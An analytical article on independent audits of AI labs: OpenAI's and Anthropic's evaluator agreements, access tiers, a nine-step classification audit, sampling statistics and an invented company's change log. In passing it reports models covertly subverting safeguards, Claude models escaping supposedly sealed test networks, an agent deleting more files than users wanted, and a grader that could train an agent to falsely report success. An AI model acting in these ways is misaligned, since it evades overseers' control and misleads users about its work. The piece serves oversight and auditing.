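Someone working inside an AI developer can read records that never appear in a public change log. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has let outside teams test early copies of its models since GPT-4, but those tests mostly examined what a model could do. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

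### What OpenAI's four assessors may examine

The agreements cover models during training and internal use, the stages that OpenAI's early safety rules mostly left out.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run |
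| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has a team of six for four months. Besides the training incentives described earlier, it will check whether hard testing makes the models subvert their safeguards, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts.

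METR can set its own priorities within the run and sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. A wider assessment of monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. thezvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the same week, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that count is roughly right, most of the incidents probably happened outside the run METR is studying.

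The largest run is a sensible place to start because it may well produce the most capable model. But OpenAI chose that run, and the July prototype showed that the run a developer worries about most may not be the one that goes wrong.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

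Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

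Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi thinks the assessments are worth having but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

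The interview rule seems the most damaging to an audit of classifications. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. At the Dallas radar facility, whistleblowers exposed mislabelling that the FAA's own audit had missed. People who know what their employer left off a list are unlikely to tell an auditor if the employer will be involved first.

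### Anthropic's arrangement and the scales of access

Anthropic had gone further a month earlier, despite the lack of standards. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

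METR's previous terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication. Anthropic did not block or redact anything, but readers could not have checked an unpublished review.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. The company is developing three tiers. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier.

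Neither company has settled who should pay for evaluations. Anthropic directly funds its evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

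*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale that combines what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
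| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each token | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See all internal activity and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The time available also matters. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments on the paper's scale last more than 20 working days.

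The scale was designed for testing a model's dangerous capabilities and is useful for that, but it is less helpful for deciding what to test. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could examine every part of it without learning that the developer was training a second. Someone also has to judge an update "minor" before AL1 seems appropriate, and OpenAI got that judgement wrong with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

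METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a better unit of assessment, the whole company, including its most capable internal models. The exercise was designed to be repeated at intervals, whether or not any company was releasing anything. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers know where a test is likely to be informative, but if they alone choose the time and depth, an assessor will rarely examine anything the developers have wrongly dismissed as unimportant.

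### Nine steps

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The failures in this industry and older ones suggest a procedure.

1. List everything the developer runs, including unreleased models, tests, and services that only staff or contractors use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted 11 months. An auditor who began with a list of products for customers could easily have missed it. Computing bills and access logs are a better starting point than the developer's own list of safety systems.
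2. Treat every item as safety-relevant until someone writes down a reason to exclude it. The grid companies would then have had to defend each substation they left out.
3. Trace what each item depends on, and what depends on it. This could have caught the code update behind Grok's July 2025 outburst. Tests have dependencies too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment which looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a test can lose its value without anyone editing it.
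4. Apply both inclusion tests, and keep an item if it passes either. The consequence test would have caught the relief valve at Three Mile Island.
5. Add up the small changes since the version that someone last assessed. OpenAI thought each part of the GPT-4o update looked beneficial separately.
6. Keep a register of reclassifications with the old category, the new one, the date, the reason and the name of the person who decided. It would have shown staff closing the O-ring reports five days before Challenger's launch.
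7. Restate past figures under both the old and the new categories. At Dallas, a total of controller errors, pilot deviations and non-events would not have moved when managers switched the labels.
8. Check a sample of the excluded items. In the Dallas sample, 8 of 32 pilot deviations were really controller errors. An auditor who replayed the radar data for ten of the 32, chosen at random, would have had a 97% chance of hitting at least one.
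9. Report what nobody examined, and who decided that. At the review before Columbia's last launch, a required line reading "foam loss on STS-112: not discussed, deferred by the programme board" would at least have put the omission in front of everyone present.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a decent model for the register. It keeps the company's former safety goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, has a completion date of 6 October and a removal date of 19 October, so a reader can compare what Anthropic promised in February with what it later counted as done. The archive covers goals but not the classification of parts or incidents.

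For the last step, Jurkovic and colleagues begin their review by stating which document they used, that the review was "relatively lightweight", and what power Anthropic had over it. METR also used its right to disclose, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. These disclosures help readers judge how far to trust the result without revealing the developer's secrets.

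The list has to come before the sample, because nobody can draw an item at random if it isn't on the list.

### How many excluded items to check

If a share *p* of the excluded items is misclassified, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items include no error is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ when the list is much longer than the sample. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, that chance is about 0.05. So if an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen items and finds no error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the excluded items are misclassified.

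Stricter limits need much larger samples.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Items to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% are misclassified | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one of the 59 items is wrong, the auditor can claim only that fewer than about 8% of the full set are wrong. To support the 5% limit while allowing for one error, the auditor would need to plan a sample of 93 items from the start.

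The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who notices only four errors in five needs 74 clean items instead of 59. The auditor must also draw the sample, because the calculation is meaningless if the developer chooses the 59 items or tidies up the entries after learning which ones they are.

This kind of sampling can find common mistakes but will probably miss a single serious one. Suppose a developer has excluded 1,000 items, of which 999 are trivial and one is a setting that connects a test machine to the internet. A sample of 59 items has a 5.9% chance of including that setting, and the auditor would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance. Even if fewer than 5% of the items are misclassified, there could be as many as 49 errors, and the setting could be one of them.

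Auditors therefore also need to choose some items deliberately. Good candidates are:

- items that left the strict category in the past year;
- items on which many others depend;
- anything that could let a model act outside the company;
- items whose reason for exclusion looks copied from another entry;
- items that employees bring up without being asked.

If the auditor picks 40 items this way and the method would catch such a setting half the time, the chance of finding it rises from 6% to a little over 50%. The 50% catch rate is a guess, but an audit team can test it. A colleague could add ten items already known to be critical to a copy of the list, without marking them, and count how many the auditor selects.

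The auditor should report results for the two samples separately. The deliberately chosen items can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other items, because the auditor picked them as likely to contain errors. Finding six errors in those 40, for example, does not mean that 15% of the whole list is wrong.

### Eight changes at an invented company

A company trains its own model and sells an AI agent that organises customers' files. An outside team assessed the whole system in January. The change log for March has eight entries. Staff labelled only one of them, a change to the filter, as safety-relevant, and called it minor.

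| Change | Company's label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the agent should not repeat a warning the user has dismissed | Style | Include, and limit to actions the user can undo |
| Grader: a new score rewards tasks that users mark as finished | Quality | Include with a high grade, and test before the main training run |
| Filter: a higher threshold for blocking requests | Safety, minor | Include, with a full review against January's version |
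| Tool permission: the agent may delete files without asking each time | Feature | Include with a high grade, and refuse for permanent deletion |
| Test network: test machines may download code from the company's software store | Infrastructure | Include with the highest grade, and stop tests that use tools |
| Server: an identical machine replaces a broken one | Maintenance | Exclude, with a reason |
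| Billing page: a new layout | None | Exclude, with a reason |
| Incident labels: some cases of the agent exceeding its instructions become "quality bugs" | Administration | Refuse, and restate the figures |

The prompt edit and the tool permission each look tolerable on their own. Before March, a user would lose an important file only if they confirmed its deletion after the agent failed to warn them or they ignored its warning. Someone reviewing only the prompt edit could reasonably say that the user still has to confirm, and someone reviewing only the tool permission could say that the user still gets a warning. With both changes in place, the user can't rely on getting either. The auditor discovers this by tracing dependencies, and solves it by letting the agent delete without asking only if the files go to a folder from which the user can recover them for 30 days.

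The new grader has no safety purpose. But users often mark a task as finished because the agent says it is, so the score may train the agent to claim success even when it has failed. The auditor has the company run a small training experiment, which must come before the main run, to compare how often the agent falsely reports finishing a task under the old grader and the new one.

The company requires a full review if a filter change lowers the share of harmful test requests blocked by more than two percentage points. March's change lowers it by one point, from 96% to 95%. Three earlier changes since January also lowered it by one point each, so the share has fallen from 99% to 95% in total. A full review may still accept the new threshold, perhaps because the filter had been blocking too many innocent customers, but the reviewers should know that they are accepting a fivefold increase in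 the harmful requests that get through, from 1% to 5%.

The company regarded the network setting as a convenience for its engineers. The auditor asks what the software store connects to and learns that it fetches new packages from the internet. The test machines are still officially isolated, but a model that gained control of the store might be able to reach the internet through it. According to Tom's Guide, Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that Anthropic believed were sealed, and then got into outside organisations' systems. The auditor wants the tests stopped until an engineer copies the necessary packages across by hand and shows that the machines can reach nothing else.

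Excluding the server takes a few minutes. The replacement has the same hardware and software and gives the same answers to a fixed set of requests. The billing page sends nothing to the model and displays none of its output. Both entries go into the pool of excluded changes with those reasons, and the auditor may draw them later for the random check.

The incident labels take the longest to work out. The company reported 20 incidents for the last quarter of last year and 12 for the first quarter of this year, a fall of 40%, but staff had moved ten of the new quarter's reports into the other category.

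| | Previous quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| As the company reported them | 20 | 12 |
| Old categories throughout | 20 | 22 |
| New categories throughout | 11 | 12 |

Under either definition, applied consistently, incidents rose by about a tenth. The auditor then reads the ten reports and finds that in most of them the agent had deleted more files than the user wanted. Whoever approved the tool permission should have seen these cases, but the new label had taken them out of the incident file. An honest member of staff could have made that change, since every one of those users got the files back, but that was because the agent had not yet been allowed to delete anything permanently.

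Six of the eight changes end up inside the boundary, where the company had put just one. Only three of the six get a high grade.

### Cost, confidentiality and attention

The cost of this is small for a company that trains frontier models. Suppose the company excludes 400 changes a month. If its staff spend five minutes writing the reason for each, that takes about 33 hours. The auditor might need an hour for each of 59 random items and three hours for each of 40 chosen ones, or 179 hours. These times are guesses, but they add up to a little over five weeks of one person's work every month.

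Qualified people are the scarcer resource. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the nonprofit struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Developers also have to spare staff to supervise the auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle communication, and adopting common standards so that each assessment doesn't start with a new negotiation. Software could fill in the reasons for like-for-like replacements. A smaller auditor could do the random check quarterly instead of monthly, as long as it sampled from all the changes since the previous check.

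Confidentiality is a better objection, because the information that would settle whether a model is dangerous is sometimes what a rival would most like to have. Even limited access can reveal sensitive information, since the token probabilities available at AL2 can help someone work out a model's size and design. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them.

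An audit of classifications requires less secret information than an audit of capabilities. To judge the new grader, the auditor has to know what it rewards and which tests followed, but doesn't need its formula. The list of excluded items is also sensitive, because an attacker could use it to find where protection is weakest. It can stay on the developer's computers while the auditor publishes the number of items, the kinds of reason given and the error rates. Occasionally the reason for an exclusion will itself be secret, and the developer will have to either show it to the auditor or accept a public statement that nobody outside has checked that item.

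The last objection is that an auditor who tries to examine everything won't examine any of it properly. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He has seen security audits that found real problems wherever the auditors had time to look and gave false assurance about the rest.

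He is probably right about the six people, and his suggestion to grow the team as models become more capable is good. But a narrower scope would not solve the problem he describes, because the developer would then have decided in advance where the auditors had time to look. Auditors can start with a full list without giving everything on it equal attention. The invented company's auditor could finish with the server and the billing page in a morning and spend the rest of the week on the test network and the deleted files.

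If the developer excluded 400 changes a month, the same auditor would read 99 and rely on the developer's judgment for the other 301. The published report should include both numbers and name whoever set the limit.
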